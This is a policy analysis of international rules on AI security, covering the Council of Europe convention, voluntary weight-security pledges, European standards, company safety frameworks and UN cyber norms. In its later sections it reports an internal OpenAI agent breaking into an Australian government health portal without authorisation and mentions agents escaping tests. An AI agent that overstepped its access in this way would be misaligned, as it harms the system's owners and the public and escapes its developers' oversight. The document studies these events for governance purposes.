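The convention's purpose is to make governments apply their existing obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI. The Council of Europe says that the treaty does not regulate AI technologies as such and creates no new human rights. A supporter could reply that it makes little sense to criticise the convention for ignoring the theft of model weights, because its drafters never set out to protect strategic assets, and particularly because the organisation has no mandate over defence.

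This defence of the drafters seems right. A human-rights treaty can also improve security where a strategy for winning an AI race would not. Governments have strong reasons to protect a military model but weaker ones to protect a program that decides asylum claims, because the people harmed by its failure have little political power. Articles 11 and 16 give those people some protection. But the defence also implies that the convention is not evidence that states have accepted a general duty to secure advanced AI.

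The parties could add such a duty later, since the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. A protocol on securing civilian AI would qualify, but one on military AI would conflict with the organisation's statute.

### R Street's five cybersecurity measures

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, read the convention more generously soon after the first signatures. It found "five promising cybersecurity measures" in Articles 8, 11, 12, 13 and 16. Its broad argument is reasonable, since administrators who understand how a system reaches its decisions are more likely to notice tampering, and rules on personal data give companies a reason to guard what they collect. But several of its specific claims are stronger than the convention's text supports.

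Under Article 8, states must have adequate transparency requirements, including for identifying AI-generated content. The article does not require a label on every item, and under the explanatory report, labelling and watermarking depend on whether the techniques exist and work. R Street therefore overstated the article in writing that it "mandates" clear identification. R Street also hoped that labels would help people spot phishing messages, but this is doubtful because a criminal who runs an open-weight model can leave the label off.

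Article 12 defines no terms, although R Street credited it with helping to establish standard definitions of key ones. The convention's only formal definition, of an AI system, is in Article 2 and comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to the explanatory report, technical standards should create shared expectations about reliability, but other bodies would have to write those standards.

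R Street correctly described the wording of Article 13 as a call to states, and compared the controlled environments to the sandboxes in which security engineers test software against simulated attacks. A government could set up such a sandbox, but it could equally offer legal guidance. R Street understated Article 16 by saying that it "encourages" states to manage risks. The article uses "shall", which requires states to have measures for doing so.

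The think tank's account of Article 11 is the most convincing. The think tank pointed out that the article leaves safeguards largely to each country's existing law, which could create gaps in the United States because it has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

R Street made a more serious mistake about defence. It wrote that defence systems are exempt only if their use respects human rights law and democratic institutions, but those conditions belong to the national security exemption. R Street accepted that the treaty's effect would depend on implementation and enforcement, and it suggested a follow-up report with clearer benchmarks. Without benchmarks, two governments could interpret "adequate" security very differently and both claim to comply.

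### Who has joined

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states. In early June 2026 the Council of Europe listed 20 signatories but only one party, the EU. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. The European Commission had proposed in 2025 that the EU join, in a draft decision reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*.

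The convention was not in force in June 2026, and it very probably still isn't. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts once it has enough ratifications. To be in force by 1 December, it would have needed four more ratifications by the end of August, but it had gained only one in its first 21 months.

Fourteen Council of Europe members have signed the convention, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have also signed. China did not take part in the negotiations and could join only after the convention is in force, if invited with the unanimous consent of the parties. R Street's description of the treaty as a "universal legal standard" was premature.

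The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, under President Biden. As of June 2026 it had not ratified, which would normally require the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Signing creates only a limited duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose, and a state can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation with AI companies, so it has little obvious reason to seek a Senate vote.

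Ratification might change little for American laboratories. The United States could choose "other appropriate measures" for private companies and exclude its national security work. It could also use the convention's only permitted reservation, which lets a federal government limit its obligations in areas that its constitution leaves to the states.

### How the parties would check on one another

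Once the convention is in force, each party must report on its activities within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, which decides their format. The convention does not require anyone to publish them. If the fifth ratification came in mid-January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May 2027. The first reports might then not arrive until the spring of 2029, by which time AI developers will probably have replaced their current models several times.

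The conference can discuss problems and make non-binding recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so a government that suspects another of neglecting its duties cannot take it to court unless both agree.

The national bodies required by Article 26 would do most of the checking. They must be independent and have the powers, expertise and resources to do their work, although the Council of Europe accepts that they may be part of government agencies. A country could designate its data-protection authority, whose staff probably know much more about privacy law than about protecting data centres from espionage. A government could also leave the convention on three to four months' notice.

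## Voluntary commitments and technical standards

Governments and companies have made most of their promises about AI security in non-binding documents. These documents have spread much faster than the Council of Europe's convention, and one series of them has led to a European standard. A promise to protect unreleased model weights passed from a 2023 White House announcement into a G7 code, a summit pledge and finally a Californian statute, but there is much less evidence that companies kept it.

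### The 2023 guidelines

In November 2023, 23 agencies from 18 countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, led the work, and their partners included the NSA and agencies from Chile, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore. No Chinese agency took part. Contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and RAND. The guidelines divide the life of an AI system into four stages.

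At the design stage, an organisation works out what would happen if someone compromised the system, and whether the task needs AI. It treats a third-party model as untrusted code, because loading its weights file can run malicious instructions hidden inside. If the system can change files or send commands to other software, the organisation limits what the system can do.

During development, the organisation holds its suppliers to its own security standards and tracks its models, data and prompts so that it can restore a clean version after an attack. It also documents where the training data came from.

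For the deployment stage, NCSC and CISA distinguish two forms of model theft: direct access, in which an attacker acquires the weights, and indirect access, in which an attacker reconstructs the model's abilities by querying it. They ask developers to share a cryptographic hash of the weights as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so a customer can use it to check that a copy is genuine. It cannot reveal poisoned training data, because the damage is already in the weights when the developer computes the hash. NCSC and CISA also ask developers to test a system's security before releasing it and to prepare for incidents.

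Once the system is in operation, the organisation logs what users send to it, watches for changes in its behaviour and treats major updates as new versions. The organisation also shares what it learns with others.

The agencies want suppliers to take responsibility for the security of customers further down the chain, who usually cannot see enough of a system to judge its risks. This would put the burden on the companies best able to fix the problem, but the guidelines include no penalty for refusing it. The agencies also set no minimum level of protection and tell each organisation to consider its own likely attackers. The guidelines are mainly for businesses that build on models hosted by an organisation or reached through an external service. They offer frontier laboratories sound general advice, but little on how to stop a foreign intelligence service.

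### The promise about model weights

In July 2023, seven American AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that they would invest in protecting their unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. That October, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, used much the same language in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

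The sixth of the code's eleven actions calls for "robust security controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". It asks developers to keep weights "in an appropriately secure environment with limited access" and to review their defences regularly. It also asks them to run an insider threat detection programme in line with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. This gives a company a benchmark, but one that is careless with all its secrets could be equally careless with its weights.

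The voluntary code suggests securing model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Recital 115 of the EU's AI Act, which helps to explain the Act's binding rules, repeats that list almost word for word.

The G7 also promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations followed the code. The OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025, in which developers answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare companies, but they must rely on each company's description of itself.

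In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits companies to investing in protection against hackers and insiders for their "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Almost any amount of spending would satisfy this commitment. A later paragraph goes further by requiring each company to explain how it will reduce severe risks, including by "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

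The word "unreleased" describes the weights, so the promise seems to cover a model that anyone can use through a website, as long as the company has not published its weights. Neither passage mentions algorithmic insights, although the promise to reduce severe risks might require a company to protect them too.

The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework had to set out which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. It could withhold from the public details that would increase risk or disproportionately expose commercial secrets, but should share them with trusted parties such as its home government.

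### Who signed at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed at first. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and Naver, the UAE's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They included two Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax.

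The Chinese government also sent representatives to the summit (UK government, 2024), but it was not a party to the companies' pledge. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign that pledge, but they were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a domestic safety pledge in December 2024.

US agencies later accused six companies, including Zhipu and MiniMax, of distilling American models. Even if the accusation is correct, the two companies did not clearly breach the security clause, because each signatory promised to protect its own weights and said nothing about copying other companies' models.

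### Later summits and joint guidance

The Paris summit's declaration in February 2025 concentrated on inclusive and sustainable AI and acknowledged the earlier pledges without adding a stronger one on security. The United States and Britain declined to sign, and Britain complained that the text did not sufficiently address national security. The G7's statement on AI that June was mostly about helping businesses adopt the technology. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading developers made new commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. None of these meetings withdrew or strengthened the promise on weights.

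Cybersecurity agencies did more of the detailed work. Shortly before the Paris summit, France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, released *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which builds on the 2023 guidelines. ANSSI counted 19 co-signatories, and Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* lists Canada, Germany, Singapore and Britain among the countries backing it.

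The French analysis covers the larger systems that contain a model as well as the model itself. Even a well-protected model can be dangerous if an attacker uses it to get into a company's email or accounts. In its press release, ANSSI also warned of cases where a security analysis could not immediately resolve doubts about an AI component. Engineers can often compare ordinary software with a clean copy, but they may not be able to tell quickly whether a model has learned something harmful. A hospital might therefore have to keep a diagnostic model switched off for some time after an attack, even if the attacker had not tampered with it.

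In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued joint guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI. In June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of those four countries and Canada, issued a call to action. NCSC NZ announced it in New Zealand in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. The agency heads warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). They were mainly concerned that attackers would use frontier AI. Following their advice might help a company defend its network better, but the call to action included no new commitment to keep models from being stolen.

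### From British guidance to a European standard

Britain did the most to turn the guidelines into specific provisions that organisations could follow. The government consulted on a draft between May and August 2024, and 80% of respondents supported its plan. The final version, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), has 13 principles. It adds a fifth stage to those in the guidelines, covering the end of a system's life, when organisations must securely delete data and models they no longer need.

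The code is voluntary, but it distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Standards bodies use the same convention, and the government intended from the start to submit the code to one of them, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025. After a three-month approval procedure involving national standards bodies, ETSI adopted the text as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, about two years after the original guidelines.

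ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) follows the British code so closely that one definition still refers to "the voluntary Code". Britain in turn plans to update its code to match the standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

The standard's clause on model weights is a single sentence. Where weights or training data could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". This wording suits a standard that also covers a law firm's AI research assistant or a small company's fraud detector, but a frontier developer and its critics could disagree completely about what is proportionate.

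Another clause requires developers to protect the interfaces through which customers use their models, such as by limiting the rate of use. Such a limit slows distillation but does not prevent it. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million a day. If each account could make only 1,000 requests a day, a campaign of that size would need at least 1,600 accounts, which fraudulent resellers might be able to supply.

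National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. This does not oblige companies to comply, but the standard can spread through contracts, because an organisation that follows it must investigate the security of its outside suppliers and should ensure that they follow it too. ETSI has also written a companion specification for assessing whether a system meets the requirements, so a customer could ask for evidence instead of a general assurance.

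Governments can make such a standard compulsory by buying only from companies that meet it. Britain has done this with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protection against common attacks. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025) says that since 2014 bidders for certain public contracts have had to hold the certificate or show equivalent protection. A similar rule for AI suppliers would be an obvious next step. RPC's *UK’s new AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* says that the government is for now monitoring how organisations apply the code before deciding whether more regulation is needed.

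The place of EN 304 223 in EU law is also unsettled. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as a way to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, particularly for high-risk systems. But only a Commission-approved standard brings a presumption of compliance, and EN 304 223 lacks the annex that normally matches such a standard's clauses to the Act's articles. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation.

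California turned voluntary commitments into law more directly. Its SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much like those promised at Seoul. The frameworks must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation.

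| Document | Who should follow it | What it asks for on weights | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Developers of the most advanced AI | A secure environment, limited access and detection of insider threats | Voluntary reports through the OECD |
| Joint guidelines, November 2023 | Providers of any AI system | Protection from direct and indirect access | No mechanism |
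| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Investment in safeguards and "robust" controls | Published frameworks |
| British code, January 2025 | Organisations that develop or operate AI | "Proportionate" protection of confidential weights | Government monitoring of the code's use |
| EN 304 223, December 2025 | Organisations that develop or operate AI | The same as the British code | An assessment against the companion specification |
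| California's SB-53, January 2026 | Large frontier developers | A published account of how they protect unreleased weights | State enforcement, with fines |

### How the published frameworks scored

In an evaluation first released in December 2025, the non-profit organisation SaferAI found that 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework. The six that had not were Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories. The evaluation does not place IBM or Samsung in either group.

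SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It grouped 65 weighted criteria into four areas that counted equally towards the overall score: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. One researcher scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

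Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria describe an ideal drawn from older industries, so a company can score well below 50% and still be doing useful work.

Companies' scores for security showed some of the widest differences. The researchers scored companies' descriptions of their measures to prevent a model from being stolen or escaping the company's systems. Amazon earned 74% for nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft got 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. Naver, which described no measures, and xAI, which wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", both scored zero.

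A separate criterion measured how clearly each company defined the security it was aiming for. Meta scored 75%, partly for saying that only a small number of experts would have access to its most dangerous models. Google DeepMind also scored 75%, because it tied its models' capabilities to RAND's security levels and gave reasons for each choice. OpenAI scored 10%. Meta had explained its goal better than its methods, while OpenAI had done the opposite. An outsider needs both to judge whether the protection is adequate.

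Few of the 12 companies offered evidence that their measures would achieve their goals, and eight scored 10% or less on this point. Amazon led with 50% because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its protections. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantial outside checks, and each scored just 25%. Anthropic expected independent audits but had not made them mandatory. OpenAI required them for models at its "High" level of capability but gave no details for the "Critical" level above it.

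### What the scores leave out

The evaluation was based on companies' documents and did not test their defences. A company with excellent security could score badly because it had published little about it, and the Seoul pledge allows companies to withhold details whose disclosure would increase risk. Amazon's encryption standards may impress a reader without making its model weights harder to steal than Google's. A company could also gain credit for stating a process, even if the process was poor.

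Companies can also break detailed promises. SaferAI points out that xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, a public description of a model and its test results. The scores may also be out of date, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

The evaluators also had a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. G42 came third overall and received the highest score, 90%, for defining its security goals. The researchers disclosed SaferAI's role and published their reasons for each score, so readers can check G42's scores against its text.

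The evaluation therefore only partly shows whether companies kept the Seoul promise. Most published a framework, but at least six did not. The leading companies have almost certainly invested in security, as they said they would. Whether their controls are "robust" depends on the attacker. Outside estimates put them at about RAND's SL3, which would not stop a determined intelligence service.

### Pledges that spread but are hard to check

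Critics doubted from the beginning that the Seoul pledge would change much. Jamie Moles, a manager at the security company ExtraHop, called it "a classic case of empty promises" and criticised its vague principles, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, called the pledge an important step but said that regulation would have to accompany it, Tech Monitor reported.

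Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. The Council of Europe's convention gained one ratification in its first 21 months. The joint guidelines became a European standard in about 25 months, and the promise on unreleased weights, made at the White House, was in force as California law in less than three years. Engineers can also revise a standard when attacks change, without asking two dozen parliaments to ratify the new version. Compliance with a treaty might be no easier to check, since the convention provides for no inspectors.

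This reply is more persuasive about companies adopting similar language than about their adopting similar practices. SaferAI calculated that a company adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That gap should be smaller if companies readily copied one another's best ideas. Some provisions may suit only one kind of business, but that hardly explains why some companies described their security at length and others barely mentioned it.

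Competition may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's framework, in the version the evaluators read, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival developed equally dangerous abilities without them. OpenAI's has a similar provision. Each company can defend the clause as realistic, since weak security at a rival reduces the benefit of its own. But if every developer reserves the right to follow the least careful one, their pledges give little protection when competition is fiercest.

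Outside audits would make the promises easier to trust. G42 has committed to an annual audit and Anthropic to a review about once a year, but both cover compliance with the company's own framework. Anthropic's review excludes "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that staff had completed each step without finding out whether a spy could still access the model weights.

Foreign governments are in a weaker position than auditors. The Seoul pledge names a company's home government as an example of who should receive information too sensitive to publish. The Chinese government may therefore learn how Zhipu protects its models, and the US government may learn how OpenAI does, but neither has a right to see the other's information, which is a serious gap for an agreement between rival states.

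Laws such as SB-53 can hold a company to its promises, but they also give it a reason to promise less. A company that commits to a specific limit on access to its weights could be fined for exceeding it, but a breach of a commitment to "appropriate" security would be harder to prove. The fine is also far too small to make the hypothetical firm buy its $100 million safeguard. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to promise less by requiring every framework to include certain measures, and EN 304 223 already lists basic ones.

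## UN norms for cyberspace and the breach of an Australian health portal

In 2015, governments agreed at the UN on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The norms don't mention AI, but they cover attacks on a model like attacks on any other system, because a model is software on networked computers. They offer some protection against sabotage and very little against theft. They were also a poor fit when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, because no state had acted and nobody had ordered the intrusion.

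### The eleven norms

Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Washington had been promoting many of them, Grigsby writes in *The 2015 GGE Report*. The General Assembly later adopted the report by resolution, as EU Cyber Direct notes, and this gave the norms political weight beyond the original 20 countries. The norms remain voluntary and do not restrict anything that international law otherwise allows.

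Six of the norms concern general cooperation and restraint, and they matter less for AI than the other five. Under these six, states should work together on security, weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident, help one another prosecute criminals, respect human rights online, answer requests for help, and not interfere with one another's emergency response teams.

Two of these norms deal with critical infrastructure. Under the first, a state should protect its own. Under the second, it should not conduct or knowingly support unlawful activity that "intentionally damages" another state's critical infrastructure or impairs the services it provides to the public. A government that corrupted a model that a foreign hospital uses for diagnosis would probably violate the second norm. A spy who copies a model's weights leaves the originals intact and the service running, so the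 norm does not cover this kind of theft, which is the kind governments fear most.

Under the supply-chain norm, states should take reasonable steps to keep products trustworthy and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and "harmful hidden functions". A backdoor planted in a model is one such function. The norm may also be the best basis for expecting states to ensure that developers protect models that are good at hacking, since the theft of one would spread a dangerous tool. A sceptical government could reply that a general-purpose model, like a programming language, is not a malicious tool.

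Under another norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities and share the remedies. Such reporting matters more now that AI models find thousands of flaws, but the norm sets no deadline for it.

Under the last of the five, states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), follows the norms through later UN reports. In one from 2021, a new group of experts explained that a state need not monitor everything on its networks, but should take reasonable steps to deal with a wrongful act once it learns of it.

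### Who decides whether a data centre is critical

Each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. The 2015 report only invites governments to share their views on the categories. Australian law lists data storage and processing as a critical sector. In 2024, Britain named data centres as critical infrastructure, and the United States reaffirmed a list of 16 sectors that includes information technology but has no separate entry for data centres.

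Other governments don't have to accept a designation. A state accused of sabotage could argue that a data centre training a commercial chatbot is an ordinary business. That argument would be weak if the data centre's failure would stop payments or hospital systems, but stronger for a closed research cluster, which doesn't serve the public but may hold the most valuable model weights.

The norm is also limited to damage done through computers. The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 fell under the law on the use of force and armed conflict instead.

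### Espionage in international law

No treaty generally prohibits peacetime espionage, although nearly every country punishes foreign spies under its own law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study by international lawyers, concluded that cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but that the way a state carries it out may.

Two binding principles, non-intervention and sovereignty, might limit the methods. Non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters that are the other's to decide, but secretly copying a file coerces nobody. Governments disagree about sovereignty. France maintains that breaking into computers on its territory can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has denied that sovereignty provides a separate rule against such intrusions. In the 2015 report, the experts wrote that states must observe both principles but did not explain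 when an intrusion breaches them. According to an analysis in Just Security, the report left several existing controversies about international law unresolved.

A foreign intelligence service that quietly steals a model's weights therefore might not be breaking international law, and the UN norms do not prohibit the theft. States with capable intelligence services have little wish to change this, because a ban would also bind them. The victim state can still expel diplomats, impose sanctions or prosecute anyone it catches.

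### What the cybercrime conventions cover

Criminal law applies more directly to the thief. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires its parties to criminalise intentional access to a computer "without right". They must also criminalise intercepting private transmissions, interfering with data or systems, and supplying tools designed for these crimes. A hacker who breaks into a laboratory's servers to copy a model's weights commits illegal access, and one who intercepts a model during transfer between data centres commits illegal interception.

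The convention is harder to apply to insiders. An employee with permission to open the files may not have accessed them "without right", and the convention contains no offence of stealing trade secrets. American prosecutors used domestic law to convict Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer.

The UN adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, with a similar set of core offences. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. To be in force by December 2026, it would have had to collect all 40 within 11 months of opening for signature. The UN convention against organised crime, which also needed 40, took about two and a half years to collect them.

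| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | October 2025 |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since 2004, with about 80 parties | Almost certainly not |
| United States | Party | Did not sign at the opening |
| China | Not a party | Signed |
| Australia | Party | Signed |
| Hacker who copies weights | Covered | Covered |
| Intrusion that no person intended | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered |

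Both treaties oblige states to pass laws and help one another with investigations. Neither is much use against a thief who works for a government, because that government is unlikely to hand over its officer and can refuse to help if it believes its security is at stake. Human-rights groups and technology companies also worry that the UN treaty could expose security researchers to prosecution. Weak protection for these researchers would harm AI security, since they find a model's flaws by attacking it.

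### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, and took both public and unpublished data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

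OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted data or retained a way to regain access. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised. ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) that the information from the Medicare portal has since become public.

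On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned organisations about AI agents because of the Hugging Face intrusion. The agency did not know that another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed an address Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and another week passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach.

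| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) describes OpenAI as conceding that it had bungled its response. The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not help officials recognise this kind of incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

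### Which norm applied

The norm against damaging critical infrastructure did not apply. It is addressed to states, and there is no public sign that the US government knew about the agent's activity, let alone ordered it. Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as a state's mainly when the state instructs, directs or controls it, or later adopts it. The 2015 report adds that the fact that an attack came from a country's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that country. The norm also covers only intentional damage or disruption, and the agent seems to have caused little damage or disruption of that kind.

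The norm on territory looks more promising, assuming the agent ran on servers in the United States. But an "internationally wrongful act" normally means a breach of international law by a state. Elsewhere in the report, the experts wrote that states should try to stop non-state actors from using their territory for such acts, so they evidently had private hackers in mind too. Even on this wider reading, a state breaches the norm only if it knows what is happening, and OpenAI itself apparently did not know in June.

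Australia could have asked the United States for help under another norm, but only after learning of the breach. The 2021 experts also expected the victim to discover an attack first and then notify the state it came from. In the Medicare case, the information that would have alerted Australia was in the United States.

The remaining norm, on reporting vulnerabilities, fits best. OpenAI told the agency about a flaw in the agency's website, and described the matter in its email as a "security vulnerability". But a vulnerability report only has to explain what needs repair. Australia also needed to know what the agent had been trying to do, what it had taken and whether it had entered other systems.

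If an American intelligence agency had ordered the same intrusion, Australia's legal position would have been only slightly better. Australia would have had a state to blame, but the intrusion would have been espionage, and any complaint would have depended on the disputed rule about sovereignty.

Criminal law is hard to apply to the breach because both cybercrime conventions cover intentional access, and apparently nobody at OpenAI intended this intrusion. The Budapest Convention makes a company liable for poor supervision only if the lapse allowed a person under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit, and an AI agent is not a person in this sense. ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

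The Australian review proposed a "failure to prevent" offence to deal with this problem. A company would be guilty if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant to break in. Courts would still have to decide which steps were reasonable for a kind of accident that developers do not fully understand.

### Did the United States have to prevent it or warn Australia?

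The closest precedent is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court did not establish who had laid the mines. It found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

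By analogy, a government that knows a company's AI agent is breaking into foreign computers should act and warn the victims, even if it had nothing to do with the agent. But states disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands accept that it does. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty. In its published position, Australia expects a state to act only if it is aware of a wrongful act and able to stop it.

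On the known facts, the US government probably had no duty to prevent the breach or to report it. That might change if evidence emerged that American officials knew of it before 10 September. Future cases may also be harder for the government to dismiss. It has known that agents can escape from tests since the Hugging Face intrusion became public in July, so a victim could argue that it should have asked developers what else had happened. That argument does not work for the Medicare breach, which happened before the intrusion became public.

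### A duty to notify across borders

Nuclear law shows what a notification duty could look like. After the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed in 1986 that a country must promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread significant radiation to them. This also depends on a domestic duty for plant operators to report accidents to their government, because the government can only pass on what they have told it.

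Both duties are largely missing for AI. American federal guidance on control incidents is voluntary. California's SB-53 requires developers to report some incidents to the state, but its provision on loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury. Neither requires anyone to notify a foreign government.

Australia wants to regulate AI companies directly instead of going through Washington. Its proposed regulator would enforce rapid reporting of incidents, including misaligned behaviour, by every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. A parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told it that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety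 checks of AI companies* (2026). A developer with no business in Australia could ignore such a law, and a poorer country with a smaller market might not be able to impose one.

A reporting deadline would only partly solve the problem of delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of its internal record of 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, because most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed. Developers therefore also need to monitor their agents during operation. Kwon said that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online when it should not.

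Setting the threshold for reporting is also difficult. If one run in a million improperly touched an outside system, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, most of them probably trivial. Requiring reports only for serious harm, as the EU does, would avoid so many reports but might also have excluded the Medicare breach. I think unauthorised entry into someone else's system is a better test, since the owner may be the only one who can judge the damage.

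### The UN's permanent forum

The obvious place to discuss a new norm is the UN's Global Mechanism on cyber issues, a permanent body that began work in 2026. It replaced a series of temporary groups and is open to all UN members. It meets in plenary each year and has two thematic groups, one devoted to helping countries build their defences. It has no power to investigate incidents or punish states.

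It inherited a brief position on AI from the last temporary group. In July 2025, that group said AI could create new vulnerabilities and make attacks faster, and mentioned the need to secure AI systems and their training data. The group did not agree on a norm specific to AI or deal with agents that act without instructions.

Hollingworth reported that Albanese raised the Medicare breach in a speech at the UN in September. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for global defences against AI threats, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). But the UN mechanism for cyber norms decides by consensus, so any member can block a new norm. Russia has long wanted a binding treaty on information security, while the United States and its allies have preferred voluntary norms.

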